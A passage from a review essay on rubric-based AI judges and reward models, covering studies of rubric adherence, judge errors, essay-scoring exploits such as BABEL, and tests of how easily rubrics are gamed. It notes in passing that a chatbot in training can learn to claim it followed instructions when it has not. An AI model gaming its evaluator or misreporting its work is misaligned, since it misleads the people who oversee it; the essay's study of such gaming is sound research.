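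Zhang and colleagues did not test whether using learned features lowers accuracy. They replaced the trained feature detector with a random layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4%, which shows only that the learned features are better than random ones. To test for a loss of accuracy, they would have to train the same half of Llama-3 on the same pairs with an ordinary output and no feature layer.

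It is also unclear how readable the features are. GPT-4o wrote the labels after seeing passages that activated each feature, and some of the labels fit poorly. One feature has the label "Ethical considerations", but one of its example passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor might approve of rewarding ethical answers without realising that the feature also rewards a polite closing line. The readable part of SARM is therefore a list of weights with approximate labels, while the billions of parameters that determine when a feature is active remain opaque.

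The weights do give developers some control. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, which raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and left other scores almost unchanged.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Rajiv Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what preference data contain, without building a new reward model. They report that, across seven datasets, a small number of features that people can describe accounted for most, though not all, of the signal that opaque models used to predict preferences.

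### Scoring one criterion at a time

A judge with a written rubric can receive the criteria all together or one at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the two methods in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using nine sets of human ratings that covered chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and conversations. The judge gave a verdict on every criterion under both methods, so the only difference was how it received them.

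Judging by separate criteria instead of the whole rubric changed many verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict 86% of the time when it judged some of the material twice with the whole rubric, but only about 77% of the time when it used the whole rubric once and separate criteria once. The drop was similar for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and smaller for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Accuracy changed much less. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with human ratings by quadratic-weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. On the seven sets with graded levels, average agreement changed by at most 0.03. Reading the whole rubric gave slightly higher agreement for essays (0.21 against 0.18) and for one set of conversations (0.56 against 0.53), and slightly lower or equal agreement for most of the other sets. These averages include three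 language models and a fourth judge whose verdicts were the same in both conditions, so agreement for the language models alone changed a little more.

The largest loss that Rao and Callison-Burch discuss was for Gemini on ratings of chatbot replies, where it was 4.5 points less accurate with the whole rubric than with separate criteria. That difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Even with separate criteria, Gemini's accuracy on these ratings was only 54.6%, and giving every reply the same rating would have been right 60% of the time. Considering criteria separately therefore seems to lose almost no accuracy, but it costs about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini.

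These judges did not have to combine their verdicts into a grade. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested what happens when they do. They compared five ways for a language model to grade a response:

- Single rubric: the model reads the whole rubric and gives a grade.
- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
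- List of items: the model checks each required item separately, and a program counts the items present.
- Criteria decomposition: a language model breaks a general rubric into smaller criteria, and a program adds up the weighted scores.
- Prompt optimisation: software called DSPy repeatedly adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The measure of error was the average distance from the experts' grade, divided by the width of the scale. On HarmBench, which grades harmful responses from 0 to 3, an error of 0.1 means that grades were off by 0.3 on average. The table shows two of the five models that Dev and colleagues tested, and lower numbers are better:

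| Task | How the grade was divided | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, divided | Claude 3.5 Haiku, single rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Criteria decomposition | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Harmful responses | Criteria decomposition | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Ordering DNA online | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

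Dividing the grade usually made it less accurate. The exception was the biology task, where each question has a list of up to 22 items. Checking them one by one reduced the error for the three smaller models, probably because such models have trouble keeping track of a long list. There were only 48 biology answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

A single rubric was the best method overall. Dev and colleagues stress its lead over Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, but Prometheus is built on a much older language model and is a weak baseline. The comparison between a single rubric and a divided one doesn't have this problem, because the same model used both. But the result may not apply to current models, since all five models in the report were already old when it came out.

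Divided grades can be less accurate partly because experts don't always add up points. Most readers would consider a condolence letter a failure if it named the wrong person, but under a weighted sum it would still earn points for warmth and good grammar. Poor weights may also reduce accuracy. Dev and colleagues fitted the weights to 85 artificial examples and suspect that the results did not carry over to real responses. Better weights, or a rule that some faults are decisive, might recover some of the lost accuracy.

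As a safeguard that only readable criteria allow, a person reviewed the smaller criteria and their weights and could change anything that did not match their understanding of the subject. The reviewers found nothing to change, even in the version that more than doubled GPT-4.1's error on harmful responses.

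## Whether reading the criteria reveals how the evaluator decides

Reading an evaluator's criteria reveals how it decides only if its verdicts follow from those criteria and the reader can predict its verdicts from them. Either condition can fail. In one study, some language models' verdicts were only weakly related to the scores those models gave on the stated criteria. In other experiments, people who could see exactly how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

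### A measure of adherence

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges' overall verdicts follow from their own scores on separate criteria. For each of the 500 requests in the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. All six judgments used a five-level scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5.

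They then used a regression to predict the overall score from the five criterion scores:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall score in comparison i, fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ are the criterion scores, the β terms are the weights that fit the data best, and εᵢ is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't predict. Another version adds squares and products of the criterion scores, in case a judge combines them in a more complicated way. Adherence is the higher R² of the two versions:

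R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the predicted score and ō is the average score. If the verdict follows exactly from the criterion scores, R² is 1. If those scores are no help in predicting it, R² is 0. The unexplained share of the variance is 1 − R²:

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
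| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The squares and products raised R² by less than 0.04, so a simple non-linear rule doesn't explain the rest.

The judges also barely distinguished between the criteria. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so answers that scored well on style almost always scored well on correctness too. It may seem odd that the criterion scores agree so closely with one another but predict the verdict so badly. Suppose a judge compares four pairs of condolence letters, with high scores favouring letter A:

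| Pair | Warmth | Tact | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Warmth and tact have a correlation of 1, so knowing both is no more useful than knowing one. The best linear prediction of the verdict, 2.1 + 0.3 × warmth, leaves 91% of the variance unexplained, so something other than warmth and tact is deciding most of these verdicts.

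Averaging could contribute to the same pattern. If the correlations compare models' average scores and the regression uses individual verdicts, scores on the criteria could differ for many answers and still rank the models in the same order.

### What the measure misses

A judge can follow its rubric and still produce a low R². Feuer and colleagues' prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the task at hand. A judge following this instruction might decide mostly by correctness for a tax question and mostly by style for a poem. The regression fits one set of weights to all tasks, so it would count this as poor adherence. But changing the weights matters only when scores differ across criteria, so this explanation works only if the scores for individual answers differ more than the correlations suggest.

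Part of the gap between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B may come from failures to follow the output format. When the software could not find a score in a judge's output, it recorded a tie. This happened with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but with 13% to 21% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it judged all five criteria without reasoning.

Random variation also lowers R². A judge that gives different verdicts when it sees the same letters twice is unreliable but may have no hidden criterion. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless treats all the unexplained variance as implicit bias. It also describes √(1 − R²) as the fraction of variance that comes from outside the rubric, which would raise GPT-4o-mini's figure from 26% to 51%.

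That paper repeats Feuer and colleagues' results instead of measuring newer judges. The judges in those results are old (a GPT-3.5-Turbo version from January 2024 and GPT-4o-mini from July 2024), so the figures are weak evidence about how closely current models follow a rubric.

A high R² can be misleading too. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer letter, then gives it higher marks for warmth, tact and everything else. Its criterion scores would predict its verdicts perfectly, although length decided both. Correlations above 0.93 between criterion scores are consistent with such a judge but don't prove that length decided the scores, because good answers are often good in several ways. An auditor could test for this by lengthening a letter without making it warmer or more tactful and checking whether those marks rise.

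Feuer and colleagues found that the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the benchmark's final ratings of models, and they argue that the ratings hide the judges' inconsistency. Averaging over hundreds of requests cancels random variation, which helps when comparing models but not when a judge scores a job applicant once. A regression on five criteria can also fit closely by chance when there are only about a dozen models in a set.

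### Whether models agree on what a criterion means

A model might follow a rubric more closely if it wrote the rubric itself. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write rubrics for judging conversations, replies to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model then scored texts with its own rubrics and with human-written ones, with and without worked examples. The researchers conclude that models interpret their own rubrics best, human rubrics less well and other models' rubrics worst.

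Their results do not support the first part of that ranking. The correlation between scores with and without examples averaged 0.71 for the models' own rubrics and 0.76 for human-written ones. The models' scores did match human scores less well, but that comparison does not measure how consistent the models' own scores are.

The evidence that interpretation depends on the subject is stronger. When different models applied Llama 3.3's rubric for conversations, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.73 and 0.81 for each criterion. For its rubric for biomedical summaries, alpha was between −0.04 and 0.16. On the "Accuracy" criterion it was 0.001, so the models agreed no more than they would by chance about which summaries were accurate. An auditor who saw "Accuracy" in that rubric would learn very little about which summaries a particular model would mark down. These models are old, and newer ones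 may know enough biology to agree more often.

### Errors in checking a single criterion

More recent models are fairly accurate when the criterion is specific. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a test made from 2,458 cases, each with one piece of work and one yes-or-no criterion. The work consists of research reports and records of coding agents, which are language models that edit software through a series of commands. The records average about 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for the reports.

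The researchers scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria a judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria it marks as unmet. Guessing scores 50%. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding. The comparison favours the humans because the researchers produced the answer key by resolving disagreements between them. The researchers also left out about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges would probably do worse on a typical rubric.

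Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. A judge sometimes accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and sometimes added a requirement the criterion did not contain. In an example based on a real case, a coding assistant had secret instructions never to reveal passwords or to mention that rule. A user asked for a key, and the assistant refused, explaining that a strict rule prevented it. The criterion asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was not what the criterion asked about.

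Judges with similar accuracy made different mistakes. On average, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 graded coding strictly, often treating optional steps as required, but graded research more leniently. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change which answers fail, even with the same rubric and nearly the same average accuracy.

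The rest of the prompt also affects the evaluator's decisions. On a fifth of the coding cases, an instruction to demand explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An auditor who reads only the criteria could misjudge how strict the evaluator is.

Checking four or five criteria per request also reduced every tested model's accuracy on coding, often by more than ten points. In contrast, Rao and Callison-Burch found that giving three language models the whole rubric at once changed their accuracy on chemistry answers by at most 2.2 points. The effect was probably larger on coding because the records are long and the evidence for each criterion is scattered through them.

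*Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts on single criteria agreed 97.2% of the time across eight runs. This suggests that random variation is a smaller problem for newer judges on narrow questions, but a judge can still repeat the same mistake in every run. Peng and colleagues ran into the same limit when they took a majority vote over repeated verdicts. Three to five votes brought most of the improvement, since more votes can't correct an error that the judge makes consistently.

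### Locked checklists, quotations and fixed formulas

Developers can have a program calculate a judge's verdict from its criterion scores. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, does this for German law exams. GPT-5.4-mini scores each answer on ten dimensions, such as whether it identifies the issues and applies the law to the facts. The program combines these scores into a total out of 100 and converts that total to a grade on the German scale of 0 to 18.

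Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, add two further safeguards. Before any scoring, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist, and the software locks it so that nobody can change it unnoticed. The judge then gives each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes sentences from the text as evidence. A program confirms that the quoted words appear in the text, then calculates

score = 1 + (S − 1)μ, rounded to the nearest whole number

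where S is the top of the scale and μ is the average mark divided by 2. On a six-point scale, marks of 2, 2, 1 and 1 give μ = 0.75 and a result of 4.75, which rounds to 5. If too few quotations pass the check, the program caps the score below the high range.

Each safeguard guarantees something different:

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked checklist | Every text faces the same written criteria | Whether the model interprets them consistently |
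| Matched quotations | The quoted words are in the text | Whether they justify the mark |
| Fixed formula | The score follows from the marks | Why the model gave each mark |

For example, a judge could quote "I will always remember her kindness" to show that a letter recalls a specific memory. The program would accept the quotation because the words appear in the letter, even though they describe no particular memory. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that short quotations are poor evidence of qualities such as coherence, and that a small difference in formatting can make the program reject a genuine quotation.

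A fixed formula also carries into the total any hidden preference in the marks, such as one for long letters. Narrower questions leave less room for such a preference, but Dev and colleagues found that splitting a grade into them often made the grade less accurate.

RULERS also uses a regression and a statistical adjustment to make its calculated scores resemble those that people gave to earlier texts, which makes the scores harder to follow. On one set of essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement with human graders was 0.73, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa. It fell to 0.70 without locking, 0.69 without the quotation check and 0.26 without the final adjustment. The adjustment is fixed, so a developer could publish it, but an auditor who read only the checklist would miss the part that contributes most to the agreement. The adjustment doesn't account for all of the method's success,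 since the rival methods also had one and the best of them reached only 0.56.

### A fault in plain sight

Even when a formula guarantees adherence to the criteria, someone still has to notice what is wrong with them. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics written by a language model, Qwen3-14B, with physicians' rubrics for the same health questions. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, who asked what to do if there were complications.

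The model wrote ten criteria for judging a reply. One deducts five points if the reply "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Avoiding such suggestions is good, so the criterion should add points. Four other criteria have the same fault. The formula adds up the points for every criterion a reply meets, so a reply that met all ten would gain 17 points, lose 17 and finish with zero.

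Anyone who checked the signs could find this fault without testing the evaluator. But readers can also miss it. The paper, for example, describes rubrics of this kind as "broadly safe and directionally correct". The fault may also have affected the results. On 300 questions, physicians' replies averaged −0.035 under such rubrics, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

Dhole and Agichtein's remedy, RubricRAG, shows the model rubrics that physicians wrote for similar questions before the model writes its own. By the paper's measure of similarity, the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 56% to 42%. The average score for physicians' replies rose to about 0.4. However, the new rubrics were more repetitive, and the one for the woman in labour still had a criterion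 with the wrong sign.

One of Dhole and Agichtein's stated aims is to create rubrics that human users can understand, but the experiments measure how similar the rubrics are to physicians' rubrics and how useful they are to AI judges. Neither measure shows whether a reader could use a rubric to predict a verdict or find a fault.

### When seeing the workings makes people less careful

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented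 the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-fact model followed that model's, although following the predictions would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. An experiment with prices closer to the US average gave the same result.

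The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth for people who received no warning, but not for those told that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to look at that they failed to notice the odd apartment. In the first two experiments, participants had also guessed the model's prediction before giving their own, which may have drawn their estimates toward it. The difference still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left that step out, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.

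The experiments are strong evidence against assuming that readable criteria help people catch mistakes, but weaker evidence about audits. Participants were members of the public estimating prices, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model. They also saw a formula for apartment prices, which may be harder to relate to a single case than a rubric about a letter.

Longer criteria probably make it harder to work out how an evaluator decides. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would predict and how changing one input would affect a prediction. People became less accurate as the number of operations rose. This is a concern for evaluators that get their accuracy by combining dozens of programs or criteria, even if each one is easy to read.

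### Expert readers with time and tools

Defenders of readable criteria can reply that auditors differ from these participants because they have more time, know the subject and read the criteria to find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their own model gave too much weight to bathrooms, and used this to design the apartment that it would misprice. They say that an opaque model would have been much harder to examine in this way. The doctors who recognised the false rule about asthma in the pneumonia model also knew the subject well. By contrast, the people who judged mathematical solutions in OpenAI's experiment had only 45 seconds for each.

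These examples show that experts can find faults by reading the criteria, but not how often they do, because nobody counted the faults they missed. A better test would be to plant known faults in several evaluators, show the criteria to half the auditors and only scored examples to the rest, and compare how many faults each group found in the same time.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied readers closer to real auditors. Nine people who build products with language models had up to 40 minutes to create an evaluator. Most worked on the suggested task, in which a language model picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets and described them. A tool called EvalGen proposed criteria, which participants could edit, then wrote several versions of each as Python code or as instructions for a judge. Participants marked sample outputs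 as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the versions that best matched their marks.

Reading EvalGen's criteria and code was useful to participants because it showed them choices they could object to, which an opaque evaluator would have hidden. All but one were pleased with how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and they deleted the ones they disliked. Two also wanted to replace pieces of code that EvalGen had chosen, and one of them called its method of counting names "weird".

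But participants could not settle on their criteria by reading alone. As they marked more outputs, they changed what a criterion meant, added new criteria and sometimes went back to change earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to judge outputs, but they also discover criteria in the process. While marking, one participant found rules that were not in the original instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

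Suppose an auditor approves "mentions the dead person by name" as a criterion for condolence letters. The auditor may then read a moving letter to a widow that says "your husband" throughout, and decide that the criterion is too strict. Its wording alone would not have revealed the problem. Auditors therefore need to see a rubric alongside answers the evaluator has scored, and to be able to revise their opinion of the rubric.

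Tools do not guarantee a satisfactory result either. The nine participants rated the final evaluator's agreement with their marks at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. A separate test suggests that human involvement was still worthwhile. On descriptions of Amazon products, four checks based on criteria the researchers chose caught 73% of bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, the two methods were equally accurate, but the researchers' criteria needed three checks instead of five, which left less for an auditor to read.

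## Whether readable criteria are easier to game

An auditor who reads an evaluator's criteria can find faults in them, but so can anyone who wants a better score. If a rubric for condolence letters gives two points for recalling a specific memory, a writer who has seen the rubric can make up a memory. The letter then meets the criterion as written, even though the criterion was meant to reward writers who had thought about the person who died.

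### What happens when people respond to the rule

Strategic classification is the formal study of people who change their features to get a better verdict. In the standard model, from *Strategic Classification* (2015), the evaluator's owner publishes a rule, and people then decide whether to change their features. A person who changes features x to u gets

payoff = f(u) − c(x, u)

Here f(u) is 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and c(x, u) is the cost of the change. Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so nobody will make a change that costs more than 2.

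Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and only those whose honest score is above 60 will repay. Applicants can raise their scores by, for example, opening credit cards they don't need. Each extra point costs 0.1, and they can spend up to 2, which buys 20 points. If the lender announces a pass mark of 60, everyone with an honest score above 40 will get a loan, including many who won't repay. If it announces 80, only applicants with honest scores above 60 can reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes. But an applicant with an honest score of 65 has to waste 1.5 on 15 extra points.

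Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens if the lender hides such a rule and applicants have to guess it. Suppose they guess that the pass mark is 75 when it is 80. An applicant with 65 raises their score to 75 and fails, and one with 77 does nothing and also fails. The lender refuses everyone between 60 and 80, all of whom would have repaid. If honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, 20% of the lender's decisions are wrong. If applicants guess 85 instead, those between 60 and 65 give up, and 5% of decisions are wrong.

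Ghalme and colleagues call this loss the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error when people guess the rule − error when they know it

Hiding a rule raises its error rate whenever secrecy changes the verdict for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 10% of people, and hiding it changes the verdict for 30%. At most 10% of people can have a mistake corrected, so at least 20% get a new one, and the error rate rises by at least 10 percentage points.

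Keeping the rule secret can also help. If applicants learned nothing about the rule and changed nothing, the lender could use a secret pass mark of 60, make no mistakes and save everyone the cost of the credit cards. But people do learn about secret rules. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct SCHUFA's credit-scoring formula.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated such learning with 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 points when the simulated applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with little information were hurt most. The lender refused about half of the qualified ones it would have approved under a published rule. However, the simulated applicants followed a formula, and accuracy was measured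 against the platform's own risk ratings, not records of who repaid.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a similar idea in a large field experiment in Kenya. They modelled how hard it is to fake different behaviours and designed rules that would still work if everyone knew them. These rules outperformed rules from standard methods.

Raising the pass mark only works if gaming is expensive. If an extra point cost 0.01 instead of 0.1, every applicant could afford to reach 100, and no pass mark would separate good borrowers from bad ones. The lender would need criteria that are harder to fake. Evaluators of text often have this problem, because adding headings or long words to an answer takes almost no effort.

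### Nonsense essays with top marks

The American test maker ETS has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that used a "small, intuitive, and meaningful set of features", including the rarity and length of the essay's words, and calculated the score as a weighted sum of them. The criteria were therefore readable, but they were only proxies for good writing. Good writers tend to know rare words, for example, but a bad writer can memorise some for the test.

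ETS knew early on that people could exploit E-Rater, its automated essay scorer. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts wrote essays intended to get the wrong score. They found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and they could inflate a score just by repeating the same paragraphs. Later versions flag such repetition and send the essay to a human, according to a 2014 summary of the study.

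In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three students took four weeks to build BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into a long, meaningless essay. They based it largely on e-rater's published features. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports submitting 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score, including one that contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

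The essays also got high scores from three scoring programs from other organizations, although Perelman had not designed BABEL around their features. So keeping e-rater's features secret might not have helped much, since someone could guess that a scoring program gives higher scores to essays that are long and use unusual words. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words.

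ETS responded by building a detector for BABEL essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) trained a random forest on e-rater's features to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human graders had given nearly all of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. Flagged essays go to a person. ETS needed the detector because even the 2016 version of e-rater, which had new features for coherence and grammar, gave BABEL essays much higher scores than they deserved.

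Perelman objects that the detector solves the wrong problem, because no student could run BABEL during an exam. But students can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and he thinks the detector would almost certainly miss that. Cahill and colleagues concede that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify. They also point out that on tests such as the GRE, a large disagreement between e-rater and a human grader already sends the essay to more human graders. BABEL therefore exposed a weakness in e-rater but didn't show that students were getting undeserved grades.

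Some indirect evidence suggests that real students have benefited from gaming automated scoring. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than human raters did. One explanation they considered was that coaching schools teach students to memorise long passages, which human raters recognise as off-topic but which raise the e-rater score.

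The repair also made the system less readable. Anyone could understand why e-rater rewarded long words, but few people could follow the random forest that now selects the essays e-rater may score.

### Testing rubrics against deliberate exploitation

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested how easily rubrics for language-model judges can be exploited. The researchers, who work at Amazon, compared rubrics from six sources. Four existing methods derive criteria from people's choices between answers, as PReMISE itself does, and AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. The audit had four parts:

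- Structure: three models checked whether each criterion measures one thing, avoids contradictions, can be judged from the answer, is concrete and has a clear scope.
- Reliability: the researchers compared different judges' scores, repeated the same judge's verdicts and reworded the criteria.
- Fit to preferences: they measured how often the criteria apply, how many distinct qualities they cover and how accurately a judge using them predicts people's choices.
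- Resistance to exploitation: an attacking model read a criterion and wrote answers intended to score well while violating its purpose.

In the last part, a judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, and another model, the verifier, decided whether high-scoring answers were genuine or exploited the criterion. The exploit rate is

exploit rate = (answers that score at least 7 and that the verifier calls exploits) / (all attacks)

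There were 500 attacks per criterion. If the judge gave 300 of those answers at least 7, and the verifier called 232 of the 300 exploits, the rate would be 46.4%. The table gives the main results, averaged over four sets of preference data, except that the share of criteria that apply comes from only one set:

| Rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Criteria that apply to a typical request | Preference accuracy | Exploit rate |
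|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 63% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 3% | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 40% | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 75% | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 82% | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, unrepaired | 4.21 | 0.531 | 58% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, repaired without lowering agreement in development tests | 4.39 | 0.519 | 58% | 64.9% | 36.0% |
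| PReMISE, repaired regardless of agreement | 4.45 | 0.488 | 55% | 64.8% | 29.9% |

No source of criteria was best on every measure. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement between judges of the six sources but also the highest exploit rate, so high agreement did not imply resistance to exploits. Judges that misread a criterion in the same way will agree and accept the same exploits.

Auto-Rubric, Xie and colleagues' method of learning criteria from a few preference pairs, had both the highest accuracy and the lowest exploit rate, so accuracy and resistance to gaming did not conflict in this case. However, the high accuracy probably comes from the judge rather than the criteria. Many of the criteria concern a single request, such as one about replacing an outdated function in a text editor. On average, fewer than one of the 20 criteria applies to a new request, which leaves the judge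 to decide almost unaided. In the five test conditions where a judge without a rubric reliably gave usable verdicts, its accuracy averaged 68.7%, the same as with Auto-Rubric.

Roy and colleagues think precise criteria that apply widely are easier to exploit because they give an attacker a clear target. For instance, an answer can satisfy a criterion that requires evidence by including something that only looks like evidence. Criteria as general as AgentEval's "helpfulness" don't give attackers such a clear target. But Inverse CAI's criteria are also very general, and attackers exploited them most often, so making criteria vague doesn't reliably protect them.

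### Repairing the criteria

To repair a rubric, Roy and colleagues gave a language model examples of each criterion's failures and had it choose from seven kinds of edit. For example, it could limit when a criterion applies, name something that should not earn points, or cap the score of an answer with a serious fault. In a criterion about good organisation, the model added an instruction not to reward headings and bullet points that add no content. The researchers kept an edit only if it lowered the exploit rate on held-out examples. The stricter version also required that agreement between judges not fall on those examples.

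The stricter version cut the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell only from 0.531 to 0.519 and accuracy hardly changed. Ignoring agreement lowered the exploit rate to 29.9%, about the same as Auto-Rubric's, with criteria that apply to far more requests.

The repaired rubrics averaged 18 criteria instead of 20, so part of the improvement may come from losing bad criteria. But the stricter repair also worked on another PReMISE rubric that kept all 20. Roy and colleagues had selected that rubric's criteria for how well they matched people's preferences, which raised accuracy to 68.6%. Repairing it lowered the exploit rate from 43.2% to about 38%, half the earlier drop.

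The verifier makes mistakes too. On 42 answers that people also labelled, it flagged 22 exploits. People confirmed 16 of these and found three others it had missed, so the exploit rates are approximate. A stronger attacker might also find exploits that this one missed. Roy and colleagues did not use the rubrics to train a model, which would have been a much harder test of the repaired criteria.

### Opaque evaluators can be gamed too

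Hiding the criteria, or using ones that nobody can read, does not prevent gaming. Roy and colleagues cite several studies in which trivial inputs fooled opaque judges. Christian and colleagues ran a search program that used only a reward model's scores, and it found a nonsensical answer that the model scored highly.

Someone who sees enough scores can game the criteria without reading them. An applicant allowed to submit trial applications could find a secret pass mark between 0 and 100 to within a point in seven tries, by halving the range each time. A language model in training learns from thousands of scores, whether or not anyone can read the criteria, and so a chatbot can learn to claim that it has followed instructions when it hasn't. Secrecy is more useful against a student who takes an exam once, though coaching schools can pool what many students learn.

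Readable criteria are also easier to repair. Once a developer sees that a rubric rewards empty headings, a one-sentence change may fix the problem, and anyone can check what changed. Developers can also repair opaque evaluators, as He and colleagues did by retraining a reward model, but that takes experiments and new training data.

### Secrecy, readability or repair

Repeated repair has the best evidence. It lowered the exploit rate in Roy and colleagues' tests and stopped known tricks against e-rater, although each fix left other exploits to find. Readability does not protect an evaluator by itself, and it probably helps an attacker who has only one or two tries. But it lets outsiders such as Perelman find faults and developers correct them easily. Secrecy may delay gaming, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults, and in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations it made the lender's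 own decisions worse. Lenders also can't rely on secrecy completely, since the law requires them to give reasons.

A developer could reasonably publish the criteria but keep some test cases secret, so that people who tailor their answers to the wording don't also know how the developer will look for exploits. This would not help if the criteria are easy to fake and nobody fixes them.

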